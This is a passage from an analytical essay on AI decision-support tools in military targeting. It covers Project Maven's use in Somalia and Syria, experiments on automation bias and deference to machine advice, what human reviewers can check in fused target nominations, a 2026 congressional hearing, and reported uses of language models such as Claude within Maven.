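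Policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Before that, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, American forces could generally target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could kill anyone they deemed a member. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the new rules lowered the rank needed to authorise a strike and the certainty required about civilians. Either change would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths even without AI. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

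The Intercept acknowledges most of this. It lists the looser rules and the greater use of private contractors as other factors, and says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the data for that. The article's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate, but readers could take it to mean that AI caused the rise, which the numbers can't establish. The numbers are evidence against the hope of some of Maven's backers that more precise targeting would visibly reduce civilian harm. If it did reduce harm in Somalia, the looser rules and extra strikes outweighed the reduction.

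The models sent to Somalia were early versions, initially trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

### The vehicle at Barisha

A strike in Syria shows more directly how a detection can lead to an attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was travelling home from work at an olive press with two friends. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The friends died, and Barakat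 lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim that he and his friends were civilians harmed by mistake, and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge in the middle of a raid whether its occupants were hostile. If Barakat's account is correct, the fatal mistake was human, though the commander would not have made it without the software's detection. Drawing a box around a vehicle is among the simplest things a decision-support tool can do, and a rule that covered only software that recommends targets would not apply to this case.

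### The commander's final call

The Pentagon responds to concerns about control by saying that commanders always make the final decision. Doctrine supports this by giving them the authority to choose and strike targets. No public evidence suggests that Maven launches weapons without approval.

Manson's reporting gives one example of what approval can look like lower in the chain of command. According to GZERO Media, she describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but came to trust it. He kept clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. This is a secondhand account of one man's experience, and it doesn't show how many of the targets were wrong. He may have stopped questioning the system because it kept being right, but that would also have made it harder for him to notice its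 mistakes.

Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, take a harsher view. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual guide to the use of AI at every stage of an attack, describes armed forces as "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". In Maven's case, the phrase fits target detection better than target approval, which still requires a person to act. The Pentagon could show how much that person contributes to the decision. Requests move through Maven digitally, so the system may well have recorded how long each target stayed on a reviewer's screen and how many targets reviewers rejected.

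## Do machine recommendations change what people choose?

A reviewer shows automation bias when she accepts a mistaken nomination despite available evidence against it. A list of targets can also change what people choose even when every item on it is correct, because it affects which options they consider, in what order, and how those options are described.

Experiments on automation bias have given very different results. In one, people usually changed their minds when a robot randomly disagreed with them. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from a human intelligence officer.

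Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, separates automation bias from the problem of missing options because the two need different remedies. A sceptical commander may notice that a recommended target is wrong, but scepticism won't show her a target that the software left out. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, took part in an exercise where an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. When a man left by a side exit with his head lowered, the system did not recognise him, moved that camera down its ranking and showed stronger matches from elsewhere. Nobody had accepted a false match, yet an analyst found the man only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested that he had left.

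### When every target on the list is correct

Suppose a commander has one aircraft overhead with about 15 minutes of fuel to spare. The software shows her three targets: a command post in a block of flats, a rocket launcher in a farmyard and an ammunition store near a market. All three are genuine, and she could lawfully attack any of them. The software ranks a radio relay on an empty hill twelfth, so it doesn't appear on the screen. The screen also doesn't offer the option of waiting until the market closes.

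When the commander is short of time, the order in which the software lists targets can decide which one she attacks, even if she has no psychological bias. Suppose that each check takes five minutes, that each target has a 70% chance of looking acceptable, and that she attacks the first acceptable one to save time. The command post, listed first, then has a 70% chance of being attacked, the launcher 21% and the ammunition store about 6%. Reversing the order would give the ammunition store the 70% chance and the command post the 6%.

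Quick reasoning may strengthen the effect because, as Sharkey warned, it tends to ignore missing evidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this habit "what you see is all there is", and Amoroso and colleagues apply the phrase to target lists. The names on a list are easy to see, but finding reasons to reject them and thinking of another course of action take effort. The commander may therefore compare the three targets carefully without asking whether she should attack any of them.

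Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point. If the software's first option comes with an estimate of four civilians in the building, and the commander sees several bicycles outside in the footage, she might raise the estimate to six. She might have estimated ten from the footage alone. Confidence scores can be anchors too, as Talbert points out, because a reviewer who has seen a score of 0.86 may look for reasons to agree with it.

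A label can have a similar influence. If the software marks the command post "high-value", the commander may accept more civilian harm, since the law weighs that harm against the military advantage she expects. But the label may only reflect the weight of 5 that staff gave to all command posts, in which case their general judgement counts twice, first in the ranking and then in her assessment of this particular post.

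The screen can also make approval the default. Talbert describes software that requires one click to approve a target and five to question it. The work that follows a query matters more than the extra clicks. If an approval takes 30 seconds and a query takes five minutes, a reviewer with 40 nominations can approve them all in 20 minutes, but querying ten and approving the rest would take 65 minutes.

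A list of correct targets can also affect how many targets an armed force attacks. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with software that produces 50 a day. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they could not find or strike them all, and software removes part of that limit. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

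Talbert and Amoroso and colleagues also argue from general psychology and professional experience rather than from tests on target lists. The effects they describe are plausible, but their arguments don't show how large the effects are in a working targeting cell.

### Blame for overriding the software

The incentive that Amoroso and colleagues describe, in which an operator takes personal blame for a wrong override but can blame the software for a wrong approval, can be expressed as a threshold. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a genuine fighter would cost a reviewer 10 units of blame, and wrongly approving someone else would cost her 2. If q is the probability that the man is a fighter, rejecting him exposes her to less expected blame when

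q × 10 < (1 − q) × 2, which is the same as q < 1/6.

The reviewer is blamed more for missing a fighter than for wrongly approving someone, so she has a personal reason to approve anyone with more than a 17% chance of being a fighter. If both mistakes carried the same blame, she would reject anyone with less than a 50% chance. Her commander may have set the confidence threshold at 0.80 because he considers a wrong nomination four times as bad as a missed fighter. If the software performs badly in a new district, the reviewer is supposed to protect people from its mistakes, but her incentives favor approving people at a much lower probability than the commander's threshold.

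Fear of blame can also make a reviewer less willing to approve a strike. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. Approving a strike is an action, so a reviewer might fear a wrongful approval more than a missed target. Which fear is stronger probably depends on which mistakes her superiors notice. If they count approved targets every evening and seldom investigate who died, she will have more reason to approve.

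*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier findings that social accountability reduces automation bias, and describes this as important for publicly visible decision-makers such as judges. A reviewer in a secret targeting cell answers mainly to her superiors, so the benefit depends on what they ask of her.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that people defer to machines. It reports a simulated drone mission run with 135 people from a university and then 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its assessment,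 they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot described itself as fallible, and its answers were random.

| | University participants | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
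| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the machine disagreed with them, online participants were less accurate than chance. The robot's humanlike appearance explains little of this. Online participants who received the advice only as text still changed their answer in 65% of disagreements, compared with 68% for those advised by the humanlike robot.

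Deferring to advice is reasonable for someone who is unsure and believes the adviser is better at the task. Participants who changed their answers had been about 50% confident in them, compared with about 66% for those who kept theirs. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent, since they never learned whether it had been right.

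The experiment tests trust under uncertainty better than it tests automation bias in the strict sense. Participants could not look at the symbol again after it disappeared, so they had only their memory to compare with the robot's assessment. A reviewer with access to drone footage or intercepts could recheck the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task "bears no resemblance" to real military procedures for detecting threats.

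### Identifying aircraft

People deferred less often in an experiment where they could usually check the answer themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

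Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it, while those who know more recognise AI's limits. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

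Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right did so 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Among those who had done worst in practice, people with more background in AI made better use of its corrections, and their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the correct answer was visible, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the risk because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and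 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and background in AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better performance, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians had taken the survey in 2022, when AI tools were less common. The cadets had also been more accurate during practice, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly compared with the civilians' 52%, although the adjusted comparison accounts for this too. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and none was yet an officer.

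The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion (unjustified distrust of a machine's advice) was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. The 702 civilians had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The paper analyses 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept a correct first answer in those trials would then count as having rejected correct advice.

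The cadets' behaviour also shows that a label can influence trained people. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had reportedly undergone "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was reportedly still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, meaning trust in proportion to reliability. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A targeting tool's test record could mislead a careful reviewer in the same way if the tool had passed extensive tests in open desert and an army then used it in a city.

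The robot and aircraft experiments differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but both suggest that people are more willing to defer when they are uncertain. Holbrook and colleagues' participants changed their answers mostly when they had little confidence in them, and Horowitz and Kahn found about three percentage points more switching in the harder rounds. On this evidence, a reviewer who can compare a lorry with clear pictures of launchers is less likely to defer than one who has only a name and a score.

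### People who distrust the software

The study closest to real targeting found that participants distrusted the machine. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of an AI tool used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

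The result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers simply defer to AI. Its participants and task are much closer to those of a targeting cell than a university student working with a robot is. However, people can distrust software and still miss its errors. Suppose a reviewer is more sceptical of software than of her colleagues, and approves 70 of every 100 nominations from the software but 80 of every 100 from human officers. If ten of the software's 100 nominations are wrong and she cannot tell which, her 30 rejections will on average remove three wrong targets and 27 correct ones, and seven wrong targets will still go forward.

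Participants given more detailed information treated the two sources alike. This is an improvement if the software is as reliable as the officers, but if it is less reliable, the detail may have led participants to give up a justified suspicion.

Distrusting a machine's output can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. By contrast, Talbert attributes two friendly-fire incidents in 2003 partly to Patriot crews who trusted the system's classifications over contradictory human observations.

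People may also follow algorithmic advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe. Horowitz and Kahn cite work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions that calls this "selective adherence". An analyst who suspects everyone in a certain district might accept nominations from there and query those from elsewhere. If the tool wrongly nominated 20 people in that district and 20 elsewhere, and she caught two of the errors in the district and 18 of the others, her overall catch rate of 50% would hide that people in the district had almost no protection.

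Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less willing to follow advice to change "civilian" to "enemy" than advice to change "enemy" to "civilian". Like the Israeli participants' reluctance in cases of high collateral damage, this suggests that the prospect of killing civilians can make people harder to persuade.

People seem especially resistant to moral advice from machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decision-making in the military, participants with a robot adviser frequently questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none said they had followed its advice blindly. But people don't always know what influenced them, and a targeting tool rarely presents its output as moral advice. Someone who would reject a robot's advice on whether to kill might accept its classification of a vehicle as a launcher, even when that leads to the same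 strike.

### Time pressure and practice

Experiments on military decision aids began well before current AI. An early trial of an aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles found that more automation did not necessarily improve operators' performance. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) warned that such systems raise problems of automation and accountability that their designers do not always recognise. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, describes an experiment with a missile strike planner's task. They hypothesised that people rely more on automation when time is short, to cope with the extra work.

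More recent work on facial recognition supports that hypothesis. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first decided alone and then saw an automated system's decision. They relied on the system more when they had less time. Matching faces is much simpler than reviewing a target, but the experiment isolates the effect of a deadline, which accounts from real targeting units cannot do.

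*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an undersea detection task in which software pointed out possible threats. The software did not improve performance at the times of day when participants were most alert. Detection with the software did not get worse as participants tired, and their use of it was reasonably well calibrated, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A reviewer at the end of a night shift might therefore detect as many real targets as before but be more confident when she wrongly identifies one.

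Working with a tool could also change how people judge cases without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it, and extended them to ambiguous cases. If the same happens in a targeting cell, a reviewer who has used one tool for months may no longer provide an independent check. Asking her to decide before she sees the tool's recommendation would then help less than it would have when she started.

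### From screen tasks to targeting cells

These experiments give good reason to expect automation bias in some targeting cells, but their percentages do not predict how often a reviewer will approve a wrong target. The table compares the robot and aircraft experiments with a targeting cell, and its last column is a judgement about the probable direction of each difference.

| | Experiments | Targeting cell | Probable effect in the cell |
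|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice | Random | Usually much better | More automation bias, but fewer wrong recommendations |
| Number of decisions | 10 or 12 | Sometimes dozens a day | More automation bias, as checking becomes routine |
| Consequences of a mistake | None | People may die | Less, if reviewers learn of their mistakes |
| Other people | Participants decide alone | Superiors and colleagues take part | Either, depending on what they reward |

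The first row is probably the most important. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier studies, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants in the aircraft task got wrong advice about half the time, but only about one name in 17 is wrong on the strict list from the invented territory. A reviewer who has just approved 16 correct names has less reason to check the next one carefully.

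In the face-matching experiments of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong. The paper acknowledges that people may agree with an AI more readily when mistakes have no consequences, as in these experiments. A reviewer who knows that an approval could kill a family may be more careful, if she has time.

Training helps only up to a point. The cadets made fewer errors than the civilians, but CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that poor interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports a survey experiment with more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, on what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers help show which tools they would welcome, but an officer who claims to be wary of AI may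 still approve its target nominations late at night.

Results on automation bias also don't transfer to ranked lists. The robot and aircraft tasks presented one object at a time with two possible answers, so they could not measure whether people favour the first target on a list of 40 or overlook one that the list omits. To measure both effects, researchers would have to give several groups of reviewers the same correct targets in different orders, and leave a less harmful alternative off some of the lists.

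A unit can approve many wrong targets even if none of its members shows automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may require staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. If the officers' testimony about Lavender is right, the army had authorised them to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. An officer who did so may have doubted the software but followed orders, and an experiment on her individual judgement would not have revealed the problem.

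## What can a human reviewer check?

Even a sceptical, rested reviewer who is free to say no can check only what appears on her screen. For the covered lorry, that was mainly a still image and a score of 0.86, but the tool used much more information to nominate it.

| Basis of the nomination | What she sees of it | An error she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several minutes of drone film | One still image | Earlier in the film, farm workers loaded irrigation pipes |
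| Radar trace of a rocket two nights before | Only its effect on the score | The launcher has since left |
| Signal from a type of radio that launcher crews use | Only its effect on the score | A local haulage firm uses the same radios |
| Pictures from which the image model learned | Nothing | Analysts had labelled some pipe lorries as launchers |

The reviewer can catch a mistake that is visible in the still image or on the map of hospitals and schools. None of the errors in the table would change what she sees on her screen.

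### Why the evidence doesn't reach her

Part of the trouble is that the image model used a very large number of learned weights to turn the picture into a score, without producing a list of reasons. If most of the launchers in its training pictures stood beside farm buildings, the barn may have raised the score more than the lorry did. An engineer could test this by editing out the barn and running the model again, but a reviewer with a queue of nominations can't. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI can fail in ways its users barely perceive, and that users sometimes notice a fault only after it has caused significant harm.

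Fusing the data also hides its provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from and what happened to it. Once the system has combined the image, the radar trace and the radio signal into one number, the reviewer can't tell whether 0.86 stands for three moderately strong signs or for one strong sign and two weak ones. The developers may not know either. According to Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, models trained on several kinds of data often rely on whichever kind is easiest to learn from, and a model's accuracy doesn't show which kind produced a given answer.

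Old or mislabelled records, such as the one that still listed the school in Minab as a military facility, look the same on a screen as accurate ones. A date beside the entry helps only if it shows when someone last checked the place. If an army copies an entry from 2016 into a new database in 2025, the software may display 2025. If a reviewer compares the coordinates on her screen with the database, they will match even if the record is wrong, because the software took them from that database.

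Units have a better reason to keep secrets from each other. A signals unit that hands over a full intercept reveals which radios it can listen to, and it could lose the source if that leaked. So it might pass on only a line such as "confirmed by sensitive reporting". The reviewer then doesn't learn how old the intercept is, whether the translator was unsure of a word, or whether the software has already included the intercept in the score.

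The reviewer may also be unable to see what the software rejected. Suppose it scored 300 covered lorries in the district that day, none of them a launcher, and that it wrongly flags 1% of such lorries. On average, three will reach the reviewers. Each looks suspicious on its own, and nothing on the screen shows that the software went through 300 lorries to find them. If nobody keeps the rejected cases, investigators can't reconstruct the search.

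### Why a check has to be independent

Suppose 75% of nominations like this one are correct, so the odds that the lorry is a launcher are 3 to 1. The reviewer asks for another drone to fly past at a lower angle and look for launch rails under the tarpaulin. The nomination did not use this drone's film, and errors in the new report are independent of the first model's errors. A report of rails is nine times more likely if the lorry is a launcher than if it isn't. Such a report would therefore raise the odds to 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%.

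Of 400 such nominations, 300 are launchers and 100 are other lorries nominated by mistake. If the second drone reports rails on 90% of the launchers and 10% of the other lorries, it confirms 270 launchers and 10 other lorries. The 120 unconfirmed nominations are 30 launchers and 90 other lorries. A commander who attacked only confirmed targets would avoid nine mistakes in ten but leave one launcher in ten unattacked.

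Suppose instead that the reviewer studies the still image again. The model nominated the lorry partly because of a long shape under the tarpaulin, and she sees it too. She has counted the same fact twice, so the probability is still 75%, but she feels surer because she has spent two minutes looking and found nothing wrong.

That is slightly too strict, because a reviewer may notice something in a picture that the model did not use, such as a farm's name on the lorry's door. If the reviewer is one and a half times as likely to agree when the lorry is a launcher as when it is not, agreement raises the odds that it is a launcher to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Reviewing the same picture therefore adds some evidence, but much less than a second source would.

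Software can also count a fact twice. Suppose the odds that a lorry is a launcher are 1 to 4, and then an informant gives a tip that is four times as likely if the lorry is a launcher as if it isn't. The tip makes the odds even. But if two agencies file the tip separately, and the software treats the reports as two sources, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, which is just enough to reach the army's threshold. Only someone who can trace both reports to the same informant will notice the error.

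Different sensors aren't necessarily independent either. A borrowed phone, for instance, could mislead both Lavender and the tracking software.

### Explanations, probabilities and links to sources

A common remedy is to attach an explanation to each output, such as a coloured overlay on the parts of an image that influenced the model, or a sentence giving reasons. It is doubtful whether this helps people catch errors. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

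Their own experiment examined a similar problem with fused data, using used-car prices. They asked 240 people to judge prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, and some saw written explanations. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

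Explanations improved participants' accuracy by making them follow the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right three times in four. Participants became no better at recognising when it was wrong, and an army needs a reviewer to catch those errors.

The design may make the participants look more gullible than they were. Agreement between separate sources is often good evidence, but the researchers deliberately made it uninformative in this study. A reviewer would have the same problem if two reports on her screen came from one informant. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

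*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations made people rely on the AI more but hardly changed their overall accuracy. Much of the added reliance was in cases where the AI was wrong. These results also fit the experiment with Israeli military personnel, in which more detailed information removed participants' extra caution about the software.

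Other results are more favourable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question the AI when a visual explanation contradicted a written one, though two wrong explanations together could doubly mislead them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. A likely reason for the mixed results is that only some explanations contain a claim the user can test. If the explanation is "long tube under the tarpaulin", the reviewer knows which part of the picture to check, but "activity consistent with a launcher crew" gives her nothing to look for.

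A reviewer can use a calibrated probability to judge how much checking a nomination needs. At 75%, a second drone flight is clearly worthwhile, whereas at 99% a commander might reasonably use the drone elsewhere. But the reviewer can't tell from the figure what might be wrong. A note that the radar trace is two nights old would be more useful, because she could then ask whether anything has driven away since.

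The most promising remedy is to give the reviewer the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers each assessed eight factual claims. They saw an AI's verdict, its level of certainty and, in some cases, a written explanation, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or call for more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. However, they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, so adding explanations to a targeting screen could draw reviewers away from the evidence.

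Everyone in this experiment had access to the documents, so it can't show how many more errors people would have made without them. Checking was also easy, because participants had up to five minutes for each claim and the documents were in the same window. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants clicked on any of the links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time, and a reviewer with 20 seconds would probably click less often.

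Participants also tried to judge how reliable the documents were, although the researchers had withheld the sources' names. A reviewer who reads "confirmed by sensitive reporting" has to make a similar guess about reliability, and a link to the intercept doesn't help her if she lacks the clearance to open it. The signals unit could still tell her how old the intercept is, how sure its analysts are and whether the score already includes it, without having to reveal how it listens.

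### What fused data can show about civilians

Reviewers were not necessarily better informed before these tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a Palantir video that staff used to move detections by hand through "about eight or nine systems" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Someone working that way could easily miss a warning in a system she had no reason to open.

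Fusing data sources could help most with protecting bystanders. Suppose an army plans to strike a workshop next to a house. An older method uses the house's floor space and typical occupancy to estimate that 12 people live there. Fused phone data and recent drone footage indicate 45, because families have moved in from another district. Knowing this, the commander might choose a smaller bomb, wait or call off the strike. The same footage could also show that the supposed workshop is a clinic, in which case fusion would have corrected the target nomination too.

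The estimate can also be far too low. Young children don't carry phones, batteries run out, and an army may have cut the network. A crowded house then looks empty, and the reviewer may trust the low figure more than she would have trusted a crude estimate from floor space. Blanchard and Bruun point out more generally that wrong information about whether civilians are present can lead users to misjudge the risk to them. A display that marked the house as "no data" instead of showing zero would prevent some of these mistakes.

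The defence of fused data is persuasive when the software shows the sources side by side, but much less so when it replaces them with a number. One program can do both. For example, it might show the reviewer phone data, footage and a map as separate layers, but reduce the evidence about the lorry to a score of 0.86. She would then have better grounds for her estimate of the number of bystanders than for her belief that the lorry is a launcher.

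### The September 2026 hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their concerns included how much information and time reviewers have, and whether anyone can audit a system and reconstruct its recommendations, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Such an audit would require the records that fusion and filtering tend to remove.

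The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon.

The Pentagon does not appear to have answered the witnesses publicly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stated its general position to the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That addresses who decides, but the witnesses were asking what that person can check. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that a week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with concerns that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively, and that faulty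 operations may have resulted.

More than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth a narrower question in March. If the military had used AI to identify the school in Minab as a target, they asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" (Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reproduces the letter's wording.) That question is still too vague, because the Pentagon could have answered yes if someone had only compared the coordinates with the outdated database entry and found that they matched.

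## What changes when the recommendation comes from a language model?

A large language model learns patterns from huge amounts of text and answers written requests by producing text, a word or part of a word at a time. Given the evidence about the covered lorry, it could write a paragraph arguing that the lorry is a rocket launcher. The reviewer would then have an argument to assess as well as a score of 0.86. She still couldn't see the radar trace or the radio intercept unless the software also showed them.

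### Documented and advertised uses

Most of the public evidence concerns Claude, the Anthropic model that the Pentagon began adding to Maven in late 2024. *WP*, Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Washington Post report, lists Claude's early uses as identifying possible targets, tracking logistics and summarising intelligence from the field. Claude also let people question Maven in ordinary language, which opened the system to a much wider range of users, according to Newsmax.

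*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites a source who said officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. The source had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven, which is weaker evidence than having used it. Staff would have an obvious reason to want summaries, since officials say Maven helps to process about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need a full eight-hour shift to read them.

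It is less clear whether language models propose targets. The BBC's sources say that staff fed Maven's data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Both could be right if the model picks promising sites out of thousands of reports and an analyst or another program then nominates some of those sites as targets. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that Claude also ranks targets by importance, but it names no source for this.

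The evidence that language models suggest courses of action, the alternative plans that staff put before a commander, comes mostly from contracts and demonstrations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American programmes such as Thunderforge, intended to draft operation plans, and Defense Llama, a military version of a Meta model. These contracts show what the Pentagon ordered, which may differ from what commanders use. Drinkall's list marks the use of language models in Maven as "inferred", although the paper's text treats Maven as using them to suggest courses of action. Newsmax describes a Pentagon official demonstrating how Maven presents a commander with options, but doesn't report that a language model produced them.

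Company claims are even weaker evidence. In June 2025, Anthropic advertised its Claude Gov models as better at understanding intelligence and defence contexts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*. The one-page briefs are the closest thing to a written justification attached to a nomination, but public accounts don't establish whether they argue for individual targets.

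After the Minab strike, Baker (2026) objected in *Kill Chain* that the public was arguing about Claude when the targeting ran on Maven. The language model was a late addition, and users reached it through a drop-down menu, according to Lewis-Kraus in *Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, the Russian translation of a New Yorker review. Removing Claude would have left the image models, the target database and the approval process as they were. Baker's objection is a good one when the question is what caused a particular strike, but access to a language model also changes what a reviewer may have in front of her when she decides.

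### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

The claim that language models raised Maven's daily total from about 1,000 targets to 5,000 comes from Katrina Manson's book on the project, but retellings word it differently. GZERO Media writes that the system "could process" that many. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, attributes the figure to one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and describes it as the number of targets America could "identify and hit". Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which relays a book excerpt in WIRED, credits "officials" at the agency and writes as if American forces actually hit 5,000 targets a day.

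The best available source is therefore one or more officials at the agency that oversaw Maven until the spring of 2026. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that a Pentagon memo then ordered the transfer of that role. The officials were well placed to know, but they had an interest in the programme's success. None of these accounts explains how anyone measured the increase.

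"Process" is the most plausible verb for the figure of 5,000 targets a day, because American forces struck far fewer than that in the war with Iran. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Newsmax cites. Manson also finished the book before the war began, so the 5,000 figure is probably not a count from Iran.

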